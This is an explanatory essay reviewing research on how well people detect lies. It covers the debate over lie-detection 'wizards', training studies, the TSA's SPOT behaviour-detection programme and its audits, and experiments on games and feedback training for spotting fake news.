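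The more basic problem is that behaviour gives only weak cues to lying. *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, by Hartwig and Bond, compared the behaviours that make people seem deceptive with those that actually accompany lies. The two sets matched fairly well, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two analyses. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that accuracy is low mainly because liars and truth tellers behave so similarly. If so, police officers' intuitions may already be about as good as the cues allow, and more years in the job can add little.

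Kassin and colleagues put more blame on the officers, suggesting that officers rely on useless visual cues such as averted gaze or look only for signs of lying. The two explanations conflict about how officers' thinking goes wrong, but both imply that years of watching suspects' faces are unlikely to help much.

The other problem is that officers often never find out whether a judgement was right, or find out months later, after forgetting how the suspect behaved. Even immediate, correct feedback barely improved accuracy in the training experiments, so the occasional feedback officers get should help even less.

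The feedback officers do get is also one-sided. Suppose an officer with no skill interviews 100 suspects, half of them guilty, and picks 50 at random as liars. About 25 of those 50 will be guilty. If 15 of them confess during interrogation, the officer has 15 apparent successes. The other 35 suspects picked as liars don't confess, but they could still be guilty, so the officer needn't count any of them as a mistake. The roughly 25 guilty suspects whom the officer believed go home, and most of those errors never come to light. As this invented example shows, an officer who is only guessing could build up a record of successes with hardly any known failures.

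An officer's suspicion can also change how they treat a suspect. In *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room*, Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) had 52 people question 52 suspects about a mock theft. Some interrogators expected most suspects to be guilty and others expected most to be innocent. Those who expected guilt asked more questions that presumed it, pressed harder for a confession and more often judged the suspect guilty. They pressed hardest when the suspect was innocent. Neutral listeners who later heard recordings thought that suspects questioned this way sounded more defensive. An interrogator's suspicion can therefore provoke behaviour that seems to confirm it.

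Other evidence may not correct the error. FIU News (2018) describes a study by Charman of 89 American officers, with an average of 20 years of experience, and 227 students. Officers who believed a suspect was guilty tended to see later, ambiguous evidence as more incriminating. An officer with a mistaken first impression may therefore see everything else in the case file as supporting it.

Kassin (2006) gives the example of a 1999 military trial, *U.S. v. Bickel*, in which he testified as an expert witness. The defendant had confessed to rape after five agents interrogated him, and there was no independent evidence against him. When asked why they had questioned him so forcefully, one investigator cited the defendant's body language and reactions to their questions. Because they had only his confession, the investigators had no separate way to check whether they had read him correctly.

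## Do lie-detection "wizards" exist?

Police officers as a group detect lies about as poorly as students do, but a few individuals could still be exceptional. In 2004, Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman reported that they had tested more than 12,000 professionals and found 29 such people, whom they called wizards. None had acquired the skill through special training. If wizards exist, trainers could find out what they do and teach it to others. But the tests were very short, and 29 people could have passed them by luck.

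### The search

The search began with a test from the 1999 experiment by Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank, *A Few Can Catch a Liar*. The test had ten filmed statements in which men lied or told the truth about their opinions. The professionals scored their own answers, and O'Sullivan and Ekman invited those who reported at least nine correct to take two more ten-statement tests, one about a crime and one about emotions. To count as a wizard, a person also had to get at least eight right on one of these tests.

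In *TEST OF TRUTH If sleeping dogs lie, wizards will spot it*, Payne reported 31 wizards among more than 13,000 people. The final count was about 50 among 20,000, so the share stayed at roughly one in 400. We would see a steady share if one person in 400 had a gift, but also if the same proportion of people kept passing the tests by luck.

In *Wizards of Lie Detection*, Ekman recalls the first wizard, J.J. Newberry, who trained agents at the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms. Newberry scored 90% on a ten-person test and could name the behaviour that had given the liars away. Other wizards later named much the same signs. Ekman took this as evidence of real skill, since most of the signs matched those from his own research.

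The interviews would be better evidence if people with ordinary scores were asked the same questions and could not name those signs. Kassin and Fong's trained students showed that people can give reasons for their judgments without being skilled at detecting lies.

Ekman also writes that only about 5% of the people who took the ten-person test did better than chance. If "better than chance" means eight or more correct answers, about 5.5% of people would score that high by tossing a coin.

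### How many wizards would luck produce?

In 2007, Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal calculated how many people would pass if there were no wizards. They assumed every professional was exactly as accurate as the average student had been on the same tests: 56.06% on opinions, 60.19% on the crime and 50% on emotions.

Let x be the chance of getting at least nine right on the opinion test, y the chance of at least eight on the crime test, and z the chance of at least eight on the emotion test. A person must pass the opinion test and at least one of the others, so the chance of becoming a "wizard" is

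p = x(y + z − yz)

The term yz prevents people who pass both later tests from being counted twice. The table gives the results for student-level accuracy and for coin-tossing.

| | Accuracy of students | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion test, at least 9 of 10 (x) | .0270 | .0107 |
| Crime test, at least 8 of 10 (y) | .1701 | .0547 |
| Emotion test, at least 8 of 10 (z) | .0553 | .0547 |
| Whole procedure (p) | .00583 | .00114 |
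| Expected "wizards" among 12,000 people | 70 | 13.7 |

(The students' z should be .0547 too, since 50% accuracy is a coin toss, but this hardly matters. Bond and Uysal's printed figure for the coin toss is 14.7; the exact probabilities give 13.7.)

Whether the 29 wizards support the claim depends on what they are compared with. They are twice as many as coin-tossing would produce, but less than half as many as luck would produce among people with the average accuracy of ordinary students. Students do better than a coin on two of the three tests, and a small rise in average accuracy greatly increases the number of very high scores. Going from 50% to 56% makes a score of nine or ten about two and a half times as common.

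It would be strange if experienced professionals really did worse than lucky students. More likely, many of the professionals never took all three tests. The figure of 70 is based on the assumption that everyone who qualified for the later tests took them, but Payne writes that volunteers watched "up to three sets of videos".

So the answer depends on how many people went on to the later tests, and Bond and Uysal did not have that number. They worked backwards to find how many would make 29 the expected result of luck, and did this in two ways:

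- One calculation treats the three tests as a single battery that only some of the 12,000 completed, whatever their first score. Bond and Uysal's answer is 5,390 people. Dividing 29 by .00583 gives about 4,970.
- The other starts from the fact that O'Sullivan and Ekman invited only high scorers. Such a person needs luck only on the later tests, where the chance of passing at least one is about 22%. Bond and Uysal's answer is 114 people. Dividing 29 by .216 gives 134.

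Bond and Uysal preferred the calculation for invited high scorers, which fits the procedure better. Among 12,000 people with student-level accuracy, about 324 would score nine or ten on the opinion test by luck. If 134 of them took both later tests, about 29 would pass without any special skill. If only 60 took them, about 13 would pass by luck, and 29 would be very hard to attribute to luck.

Self-scoring makes luck a more plausible explanation for the high scores. About 8.5% of students would get exactly eight right on the opinion test. If one in ten of them miscounted in their own favour, the number of apparent high scorers would grow by almost a third.

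Bond and Uysal argued that O'Sullivan and Ekman's evidence could not distinguish wizards from lucky people, but they did not conclude that wizards are impossible.

### The reply and a later quarrel

O'Sullivan replied the same year in "Unicorns or Tiger Woods: Are Lie Detection Experts Myths or Rarities?" She pointed out that Bond and Uysal were criticising a chapter about the first stages of a research programme that was still under way.

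A poor average doesn't rule out a few people from being exceptionally good at detecting lies, but the wizards' test results are weak evidence that they were. They had judged at most thirty statements when they qualified, and had scored the first ten themselves. A professional golfer's record, by comparison, covers thousands of strokes played in public, on many courses, with someone else keeping score.

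The argument became more bitter in 2008, when Charles Bond criticised Ekman's and O'Sullivan's two earlier articles on accuracy, from 1991 and 1999. In *Scoring and reporting*, Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank wrote that Bond had accused them of incompetence in one case and suppressing data in the other. They said the charges rested on a "tortured re-interpretation" of an unpublished manuscript, which Bond had kept for over a decade and cited without their permission. The exchange was about the earlier group results, so it could not have settled whether the 29 individuals were skilled.

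### Two correctional officers

The best evidence for wizards comes from a different researcher, Gary Bond. In a study published in 2008, he showed filmed statements by paroled felons to 112 law enforcement officers and 122 students. He identified two experts, both Native American women who worked as correctional officers for the US Bureau of Indian Affairs. They got more than 80% right in a first assessment and 90% in a second. They distinguished lies from truths well, with no bias towards answering "lie" or "truth", and eye tracking suggested that they decided quickly from nonverbal cues.

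This is much harder to explain as luck, because the two women did well again after Bond had picked them out. If the second assessment had only 20 statements, a judge with the usual 54% accuracy would score at least 90% less than once in a thousand attempts. Bond would have had to retest a very large number of people to find two who scored that high by chance.

It is unclear whether the women could detect lies in general. They worked with prisoners, and the people on the tapes were former prisoners. They may have known from long experience how such people talk and behave, which would be a real skill but a narrow one. Nobody seems to have tested them on other groups, such as business executives or students.

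### How much do people differ?

Researchers can also test whether ordinary judges differ in skill at all by measuring reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them. A reliability of 0 means the scores differ only by luck, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

*It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarises Bond and DePaulo's 2008 analysis of 247 samples with 12,704 judges. The estimated reliability of judges' accuracy was 0.13. Judges differed more consistently in how readily they believed people (0.43), and senders differed more consistently in how easy they were to read (0.67) and how honest they seemed (0.75). Judges who were better at recognising lies were no better at recognising truths (r = −0.09). O'Sullivan objected to the analysis, as did Pigott and Wu. Bond and DePaulo replied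 to them in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008).

Law and colleagues then looked for differences between judges themselves, by showing 12 recordings of German speakers to Australian students who didn't know the language. They thought skilled judges might stand out more if nobody could follow the words. The students' average accuracy was 45%, worse than guessing, and reliability was 0.15. Scores on tests of intelligence, hearing, personality and emotional skill did not predict who did well.

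In a follow-up with 18 recordings and 117 German speakers, average accuracy was 56% and reliability was 0.03. The best judge scored 83%, above the 80% mark often used to define a wizard, but among 117 equally skilled people, one or two would reach that score by luck. The senders, by contrast, differed widely in how easy they were to read, with accuracy ranging from 18% for the hardest sender to 90% for the easiest.

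Retesting the same people gives similar results, with one exception. *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) reports experiments in which university students judged video clips in two sessions a week apart. When the clips showed children answering yes-or-no questions about something they had done wrong, the students' performance was highly consistent between sessions. When the clips showed adults giving true or invented accounts, scores in one session did not significantly predict scores in the other. Further experiments did not explain the difference. The consistent students weren't wizards, though, since participants found every kind of lie hard to detect.

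The psychologist Aldert Vrij gave 35 police officers four lie-detection tests. They averaged 70% accuracy, well above the usual laboratory result, but Vrij says in Science News' *Deception Detection* that no officer was consistently good or bad and that "nobody is 80 percent overall."

These studies are strong evidence against large differences between ordinary judges, but much weaker evidence against very rare wizards. Suppose one person in 400 is 85% accurate and everyone else is exactly 54% accurate. The standard deviation of true ability would then be only about 1.5 percentage points, because so few people are exceptional. The chance of including at least one wizard would have been about 8% for Vrij's 35 officers and about 45% for the 240 or so people in the two experiments by Law and colleagues.

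### Evidence that would settle it

A convincing search for wizards would need a much longer test. Suppose the test had 100 statements and a pass mark of 75. If the average judge gets 54% right, fewer than one in 12,000 average judges would pass by luck, while someone who is truly 85% accurate would almost always pass.

A test for wizards should use statements from many senders, because a judge's habit that happens to work on a few of them can look like talent. The researchers should set the pass mark before they see any scores and mark the answers themselves. They should retest everyone who passes, along with some average scorers, on new senders and new kinds of lies. They should publish the results of everyone who started, including those who dropped out.

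In the experiment by Levine, Daiku and Masip, each person made about 390 judgements, which was enough to reveal a wizard. A single judge with 85% accuracy would have pushed the standard deviation of accuracy above 4 percentage points. It was only 3, so there was no wizard in the group. But if only one person in 400 is a wizard, a group of 50 would probably not contain one.

Gary Bond's experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to the full procedure, and it identified two people. Ekman, who died in November 2025, wrote at the age of 90 that the wizard research was unfinished and that he hoped someone else would take it up. He also claimed, on a web page offering a discount on his company's training, that a week of his training could turn most people into wizards. That would far exceed the average course's gain of about 4 percentage points, and the randomised experiments on courses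 in reading faces don't support his claim.

### Picking the top scorers from a short test

Anyone who selects people by a short test, whether as interrogators or as raters of a language model's answers, has the problem that O'Sullivan and Ekman had. A very high score usually contains a lot of luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next test. Statisticians call the resulting drop regression to the mean. Its expected size depends on reliability:

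expected retest score = average + reliability × (first score − average)

The next table applies this to someone who scores 90% when the average is 54%. The rows show how widely people's true abilities might vary, and the columns show how many statements are in the first test.

| Standard deviation of true ability | 10 statements | 50 statements | 200 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 55% | 57% | 63% |
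| 5 points | 57% | 66% | 78% |
| 10 points | 65% | 78% | 86% |

Levine, Daiku and Masip's figures imply a standard deviation of true ability of about 1.7 points, close to the top row. On that estimate, a person who gets nine out of ten right will probably get about 55% right next time. Very low scorers will also tend to score closer to the average when retested, so a course that admits only the worst scorers will seem to help them even if it teaches nothing. An untrained control group with equally low scores would improve just as much.

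The table assumes that abilities form a smooth spread around the average. If a few wizards are far better than everyone else, a high score is stronger evidence of skill, but a short test still picks mostly the wrong people. If 30 of the 12,000 people were wizards with 85% accuracy and the rest had 54% accuracy on every test, about 16 wizards and 240 others would score at least nine out of ten on the opinion test.

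If all of them then took the crime and emotion tests and needed at least eight right on either one, about 16 wizards and 41 lucky people would pass, so more than two-thirds of those identified as wizards would just have been lucky. If they needed at least eight right on both, about 11 wizards and only two lucky people would pass.

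## Do the gains last, and do they carry over to real settings?

Training studies usually test people right after the lesson, on one set of recordings. An employer needs the skill to last for months and to work on strangers who tell other kinds of lies. Very few studies have tested whether it does, and the largest attempt to use such training in the field, at American airports, produced no good evidence that it worked.

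### Six demands on a training study

Frank and Feeley, who published the first meta-analysis of training in 2003, argued that a study must meet six requirements to show whether training works. The table compares these requirements with the 30 studies that Hauch and colleagues collected.

| Demand | Meaning | How far the studies meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The lies resemble those that trainees face at work | Seldom: the judges were students in 86% of studies |
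| High stakes | Liars have a lot to lose | Four studies had highly motivated senders |
| Proper training | Enough time, valid cues and practice | The median lesson took 30 minutes, in the 14 studies that reported it |
| Proper testing | The test can separate learning from luck, practice and suspicion | 20 studies reported random assignment, and 11 reported lies and truths separately |
| Transfer across situations | The gain also appears with other senders and other lies | Few tests |
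| Transfer over time | The gain is still there weeks or months later | Almost no tests |

Researchers have made some progress on the first two demands. Colwell, Colwell and colleagues (2012) taught a 2.5-hour workshop to 99 professionals at a maximum-security forensic hospital, who have to judge credibility in their work. In *Catching liars*, Porter, Shaw and ten Brinke (2013) gave 42 legal and mental health professionals a full day's training on high-stakes lies, and noted that almost all earlier studies had used low-stakes ones. But police work remains poorly covered. Docan-Morgan pointed out in 2007 that nobody had studied how people lie to officers on patrol, where most officers spend their time.

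Frank and Feeley recommended more than 50 minutes of teaching, spread over several sessions with practice in between. Most courses in the literature fall well short of that.

### Parole officers, five weeks apart

In *Truth, Lies, and Videotape*, Porter, Woodworth and Birt (2000) trained 32 Canadian parole officers on two days, five weeks apart. On each day, the officers judged six videos before the training and six after it. Their accuracy rose from 40.4% on the first set to 76.7% on the last.

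A gain of 36 points is very large for this field, but much of it probably didn't come from the training. A control group of students, who received neither feedback nor information about cues, got 62.5% right on the final videos. Since all the groups had started at or below chance, the control group must have improved by roughly 12 points or more. The last six videos may have been easier, or practice may have helped. The training therefore accounts for at most about 24 points of the gain.

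Even that figure is uncertain. The experiment had no group of untrained officers, and students may respond differently to repeated testing. Twelve of the 32 officers didn't return for the second day, and those who did may have been keener. Hauch and colleagues also calculated an effect of −1.11 from this experiment, the lowest among the six studies that tested trained and untrained groups before and after. That number presumably comes from another pair of tests. If so, the result depends heavily on which sets of six videos one compares.

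The officers scored 76.7% immediately after their second lesson, so this result doesn't show how much they had retained from the first. Their score when they returned after five weeks, before any further teaching, is a better measure of whether the gains lasted. Hauch and colleagues recommended that future studies retest people after delays of several lengths.

### Computer-based courses

A computer course is easy to repeat, which could help people keep a skill. One such course, Agent99 Trainer, teaches verbal, vocal and visual cues together. Trainees choose their own route through the material, and pop-up quizzes test what they have learned.

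The two Agent99 studies with usable figures, published in 2004 and 2007, found improvements of 0.47 to 1.57 standard deviations but had no control group. Other reports on Agent99 gave too few statistics and too little detail about what the course taught for Hauch and colleagues to include them. The program may well be good, but these studies can't show that it is better than an ordinary lesson or that its effects last.

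### Why a gain may not transfer to new senders

Any set of recordings contains only a few people, and a weak cue can look strong in a small group by chance. Suppose a cue has a d of 0.1 in the general population, and a researcher films ten liars and ten truth tellers. Across groups of this size, the cue's d will vary with a standard deviation of about 0.45 (√(1/10 + 1/10)). It will exceed 0.5 in about 19% of groups and point in the wrong direction in about 41%.

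Suppose the researcher measures 20 cues of this kind and teaches those with a d above 0.5. About four will meet that threshold, with an average d of about 0.74. If the cues are independent, a judge who used all four perfectly would get about 77% right on these recordings but 54% on recordings of new people, which is no better than someone with no training.

Adding more judges would not reveal the problem, because all of them would watch the same 20 people. Researchers need more senders, preferably filmed by someone else. In the fourth of Levine's 2005 studies, trainees learned cues taken from the test recordings, an extreme version of the problem. Milder versions, such as deTurck's reliance on one of his own earlier experiments, are probably common.

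The results of different research groups fit this explanation. Hauch and colleagues found average effects of 0.57 in four studies by Sporer's group, 0.57 in two by Zuckerman's and 0.45 in three by Vrij's. Eight studies by deTurck, Feeley and Levine averaged only 0.29, and three by another group averaged −0.13. If training gave people a general skill, its effect shouldn't depend so much on which laboratory tested it. However, the recordings may not be the main reason for the differences, because Sporer's group always taught signs of truth and Zuckerman's always used statements about attitudes or liking.

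Matsumoto and colleagues found more direct evidence of poor transfer in the ten-week training at the FBI National Academy, where officers improved on videos about a mock theft but not on videos about opinions. The same officers had taken the same courses, so the training apparently helped with one kind of lie and not the other. In the Portsmouth experiment on complications, trained people had trouble carrying the skill over even from a short test to the interviews they judged next.

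### Behaviour detection at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, began testing a programme based on behavioural cues in 2003. It introduced the programme, called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), at 42 airports in 2007. By 2012, SPOT had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million, mostly in pay.

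The officers learned to recognise 94 indicators, including signs of stress, fear and deception. Working in pairs, they watched passengers in the queue, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave points for behaviour or appearance that stood out from the surroundings. Passengers with enough points had a pat-down and a bag search while the officers chatted with them. This took 13 minutes on average. If a passenger's score rose further, or the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police.

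In 2010, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the TSA had introduced SPOT nationwide without first checking its scientific basis. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) re-examined the evidence, including four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies. These found that people detect deception from behaviour at a rate equal to or slightly above chance.

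Officers also seemed to apply the signs inconsistently. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently. Among 2,199 officers at 49 airports, the number of passengers referred for extra screening ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked. Officers' experience, performance scores and other characteristics together explained 3% of this variation, and the airport where they worked explained far more. Some of the difference between airports may be due to different passengers, but the TSA had never tested whether two officers watching the same person would give the same score.

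#### The TSA's evidence

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, had paid for a study to validate the programme. The study, published in 2011, found that SPOT was 4 to 52 times more likely than random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the definition of high-risk. High-risk passengers were those who carried forged documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or whom the police arrested.

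The comparison was unfair. The officers knew which passengers SPOT had selected and which were random, so they may have searched the random ones less carefully. Passengers selected by SPOT also started the extra screening with more points. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so SPOT passengers were more likely to meet a police officer and therefore to be arrested. Some passengers in the random group were also not chosen randomly. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger.

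Another part of the study used records of about 248,000 referrals to examine individual signs. It reported that 14 of 41 signs were more common among high-risk passengers. When GAO analysed the full data, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who were not high-risk on at least one measure. GAO considered the records unreliable, so this doesn't prove that the 20 signs were misleading. For example, the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger. It also included only people officers had already picked out, so it couldn't show how common the signs were in the rest of the queue.

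Arrest figures were the main measure of the programme's results. Over two years, officers at the 49 airports made about 61,000 referrals. They called the police in about 8,700 cases, and the police made 365 arrests, or 0.6% of referrals. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and immigration offences. The TSA passed 50 to 60 cases on for investigation of possible links to terrorism, but rarely if ever learned the outcome.

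Attackers are so rare that even very accurate officers would mostly stop innocent people, so a low number of arrests doesn't by itself show that the officers lacked skill. About 1.3 billion people passed through the SPOT airports' checkpoints in those two years. Suppose ten were attackers, and the officers were far more accurate than any lie-detection experiment has found people to be, identifying 90% of attackers and wrongly selecting only one innocent passenger in 1,000. They would stop nine attackers and about 1.3 million innocent people.

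When signs are vague, officers may also fall back on a passenger's appearance. Five of the 25 officers interviewed said they had seen colleagues refer passengers because of race, national origin or appearance. The TSA fired a manager at Newark after an internal investigation found limited profiling there, but other investigations did not substantiate claims of racial profiling in Honolulu and Boston. The referral database didn't record race, so auditors couldn't check how common this was. GAO also described a 2010 study of a similar programme abroad, in which passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers picked at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers of similar appearance.

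#### The department's reply

The department rejected the recommendation to limit funding. It argued that most of the research concerned low-stakes lies in laboratories, and that some supporting government studies were unpublished for security reasons. It also said that SPOT looked for fear and stress rather than lies, and that behaviour reveals simple emotions more reliably than deception. It complained that the auditors had ignored verbal cues, although officers spent much of their time talking to passengers.

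The department was right that experiments with students don't directly test whether someone can spot an attacker in a queue. But this is a reason to run a better test, and the department's own study wasn't one. Looking for fear doesn't solve the problem either, since many innocent travellers are anxious and officers still have to work out why. GAO replied that it had reviewed the unpublished research it received, that some of the published research did involve high-stakes lies, and that officers talked to passengers only after selecting them. (The procedures also mention brief exchanges in the queue, so the last point may be slightly overstated.)

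The TSA's files also contained warnings. *The truth about lies* (2010), a review of research on high-stakes deception, is among the documents that the agency released and the American Civil Liberties Union put online. It describes professionals' performance as typically mediocre and sometimes accompanied by inflated confidence, which it calls "a formula for disaster in forensic settings".

The TSA's 2012 plan for measuring performance proposed a more convincing test, which would send actors through screening with a task designed to put them under the kind of stress an attacker would feel. The TSA could then have counted how many the officers caught. It had not yet collected such data when the auditors reported in 2013.

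#### How the programme ended

In 2015, Congress withheld $25 million from the TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. The TSA cut the list of signs from 94 to 36. The new list included how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. The TSA eventually gave the auditors 178 sources to support it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police or industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites. Only 20 reported original research, and only three of those provided valid evidence for any of the signs, covering eight of the 36.

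The TSA ended the standalone programme in fiscal year 2017 and abolished the post of behaviour detection officer. GAO reported that the TSA moved about 2,660 staff and $196 million into ordinary passenger screening. TSA officials said the auditors' recommendation was one of several reasons for cutting the number of officers. Later in 2017, GAO reported that the TSA had data on the effectiveness of its checkpoint searches, baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs, but still had none for behaviour detection.

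## What happens when people are trained to spot fake news, phishing or AI-generated images?

Training people to spot false headlines often makes them distrust true ones as well, much as lessons on signs of lying make people distrust those who are telling the truth. Training people to spot AI-generated faces works better, at least when the trainers know the generator's faults. Participants in these experiments judge text or pictures, so they can't be misled by voices or body language.

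### Untrained people and the news

Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 results from 67 articles. In these experiments, 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true headlines and of headlines that fact-checkers had found to be false. People rated the true ones as more accurate, with an average effect size of 1.12. The corresponding figure for untrained people judging lies is about 0.39. (Researchers calculated the two differently, so the comparison is rough.)

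News seems to offer better cues to falsehood than a liar's behaviour does. Pfänder and Altay point out that the outlets people trust least publish more false news, and that false stories tend to be more surprising, sensational and politically slanted. Readers may also know that a claim is wrong. The outlet's name can't be the main reason people spot false news, because they did no worse in studies that hid it.

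The usual truth bias is also reversed for headlines, as readers are somewhat better at recognising false ones than true ones (d = 0.32). Making readers more suspicious therefore adds to a bias they already have, whereas in lie detection it offsets the truth bias. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from getting people to accept true news than from getting them to reject false news.

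### Games that teach manipulation techniques

The best-known training against fake news is a browser game called Bad News, which people have played more than a million times. The player acts as a fake-news publisher, trying to win followers without losing credibility. In about 15 minutes, it teaches six manipulation techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. A five-minute game, Go Viral!, uses false claims about COVID-19 to teach three techniques. Both games are based on inoculation theory, which holds that a weakened dose of manipulation helps people resist manipulation later, as a vaccine helps them resist a virus.

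The researchers who made the games reported that players trusted fake headlines less after playing. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of their studies to test whether players had become better at telling true news from fake or only more suspicious.

Players had rated each headline from 1 to 7. For each point on that scale, the reanalysis calculated what share of the true headlines and what share of the false ones scored at least that high. Plotting these pairs gives a curve, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A separate measure shows how far people lean towards answering "false".

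The table shows the average change from before the game to after it, in standard deviations. The control groups played Tetris or no game.

| Group | Discrimination | Leaning towards "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Bad News or Go Viral! (8 comparisons) | +0.17 | +0.57 |
| Control (5 comparisons) | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The difference was statistically significant for suspicion but not for discrimination. However, the margin of error implied by the published figures means the difference in discrimination could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that the games made people more suspicious, but much weaker evidence that they did not improve discrimination.

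The original studies missed the growth in suspicion partly because some of them left the true headlines out of their main analysis. Others compared average ratings of true and false headlines, but Higham points out that the gap between these can widen when readers only become more suspicious. Suppose a reader accepts 93% of true headlines and 69% of false ones, then becomes more suspicious and accepts only 69% and 31%. The gap grows from 24 to 38 points, but the reader is no better at telling true headlines from false ones, because d′ is 1.0 both times.

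In the largest of the five studies, which had 13,564 players and no control group, players did get slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones, with the area under the curve rising from 0.88 to 0.91. However, the two true headlines reported well-known events, while the researchers had made up the three false ones. Players were already nearly certain that the true headlines were true, so extra suspicion could hardly lower those ratings and mostly lowered the ratings of the false ones.

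A later study of 1,002 people in India found a larger gain (d = 0.45). Everyone saw one set of headlines before playing Bad News and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants but swapped the order of the two sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor suspicion changed reliably. The experiment could have missed a small gain, but probably not one of 0.45. Seabrooke and colleagues also list another team's Canadian experiment with 353 undergraduates, in which Bad News increased suspicion but did not improve discrimination.

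### The reply from the games' side

Some of the researchers behind the games tested a remedy in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024). They first found the same problem in their own data. After playing Harmony Square, a similar game about disinformation in an election campaign, participants trusted false posts less (d = −0.46), but they also trusted true ones less (d = −0.32), and the gap in trust between the two barely changed.

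The researchers then added a short exercise to the end of the game. Players sorted five headlines into misleading and not misleading, then learned whether they were right and why. Anyone who rejected a true headline got a warning not to be too sceptical. With this exercise, players trusted true posts more after the game than before it. A similar exercise in Bad News had the same effect.

How much the exercise helped depends on the measure. In the largest test of Bad News, the gap between average ratings of true and false posts grew by 0.295 standard deviations, but the area under the curve improved by only 0.063, compared with 0.388 in Harmony Square. The groups with and without the exercise played in different months, so they may have differed in other ways. Two smaller experiments in the same article avoided this problem, and people who got feedback in them still did better a week later.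 None of the experiments tested the exercise without a game, so most of the improvement may have come from the feedback.

Leder and colleagues also think critics exaggerate the harm from extra suspicion. Someone who lowers their rating of a true headline from 6.5 to 6 on a seven-point scale still considers it reliable, and the researchers know of no evidence that a humorous game makes people distrust verifiable facts in general. Seabrooke and colleagues reply, in effect, that most of the news people see is true, so a small loss of trust in true stories could outweigh a larger loss of trust in the few false ones. Neither side has measured what players go on to believe in ordinary life, but the high proportion of true news supports the critics' argument.

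*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) posed a bigger challenge to the 2023 reanalysis. It applied signal detection methods to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and short videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall.

The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that all 33 experiments came from the inoculation researchers' own group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more of them doesn't correct it. Stafford still found the analysis strong enough to move him towards thinking that inoculation works.

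The two analyses differ mainly on whether the games make people more suspicious. They differ less than it seems on whether the games help people tell true news from false, since the earlier one did not rule out a modest gain. The games probably do increase suspicion in some cases, because outside teams have found an increase and the games' own researchers found that trust in true news fell in versions without feedback.

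### Learning from labelled examples

In *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026) doubt that the techniques taught in the games are always more common in false news than in true news. They cite an analysis of 141,208 COVID-19 headlines from reputable outlets, which found that 52% evoked negative feelings and only 18% were neutral. A reader who treats emotional language as a warning sign would therefore distrust a lot of accurate reporting.

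The researchers therefore taught no signs. Participants looked at 32 headlines labelled true or false, then sorted another 32 themselves and learned after each one whether they were right. Finally, they rated about 30 new headlines without feedback. The table uses the area under the curve to compare them with untrained participants.

| Experiment | Participants | Untrained | Trained | Gain in discrimination (d) | Shift towards "false" (d) |
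|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 483 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 438 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Across the three experiments, discrimination improved by 0.24 (margin of error 0.12 to 0.35), and answers shifted towards "false" by 0.43. Shown one true and one false headline, a trained person would rate the true one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 72% for an untrained person. An untrained judge comparing a truth with a lie, with a d′ of 0.20, would rate the truth higher only 56% of the time.

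The evidence for the gain is decent but not strong. The second experiment, whose control group played Pac-Man for as long as the other group trained, was the only one to keep both groups busy for the same time, and it had the weakest result. The first experiment tested its two groups a day apart instead of assigning people at random.

Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues argue that this shift towards "false" is less worrying than the one after the games. If training lowers trust only in false headlines, average trust still falls, and the bias measure shifts towards "false" even though people have not become more suspicious in general. That fits the first two experiments, in which ratings of true headlines did not change reliably. In the third experiment, ratings of true headlines also fell, so some of the shift there was probably due to general suspicion.

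Another study removed the labels and the feedback but kept the rest of the procedure. Participants did not get better at telling true headlines from false ones, and they trusted both less than before. The study had no control group, but the result suggests that people need to learn the right answers to improve, and that spending 20 minutes wondering which headlines are false can by itself make them suspicious. A bogus lesson in lie detection may make people suspicious in the same way.

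The gain didn't last. After 31 days, the trained group in the second experiment was no better than the control group at judging headlines or at telling real websites from fraudulent ones. However, the training had never covered websites, and it had barely worked in that experiment even at first.

### Phishing emails

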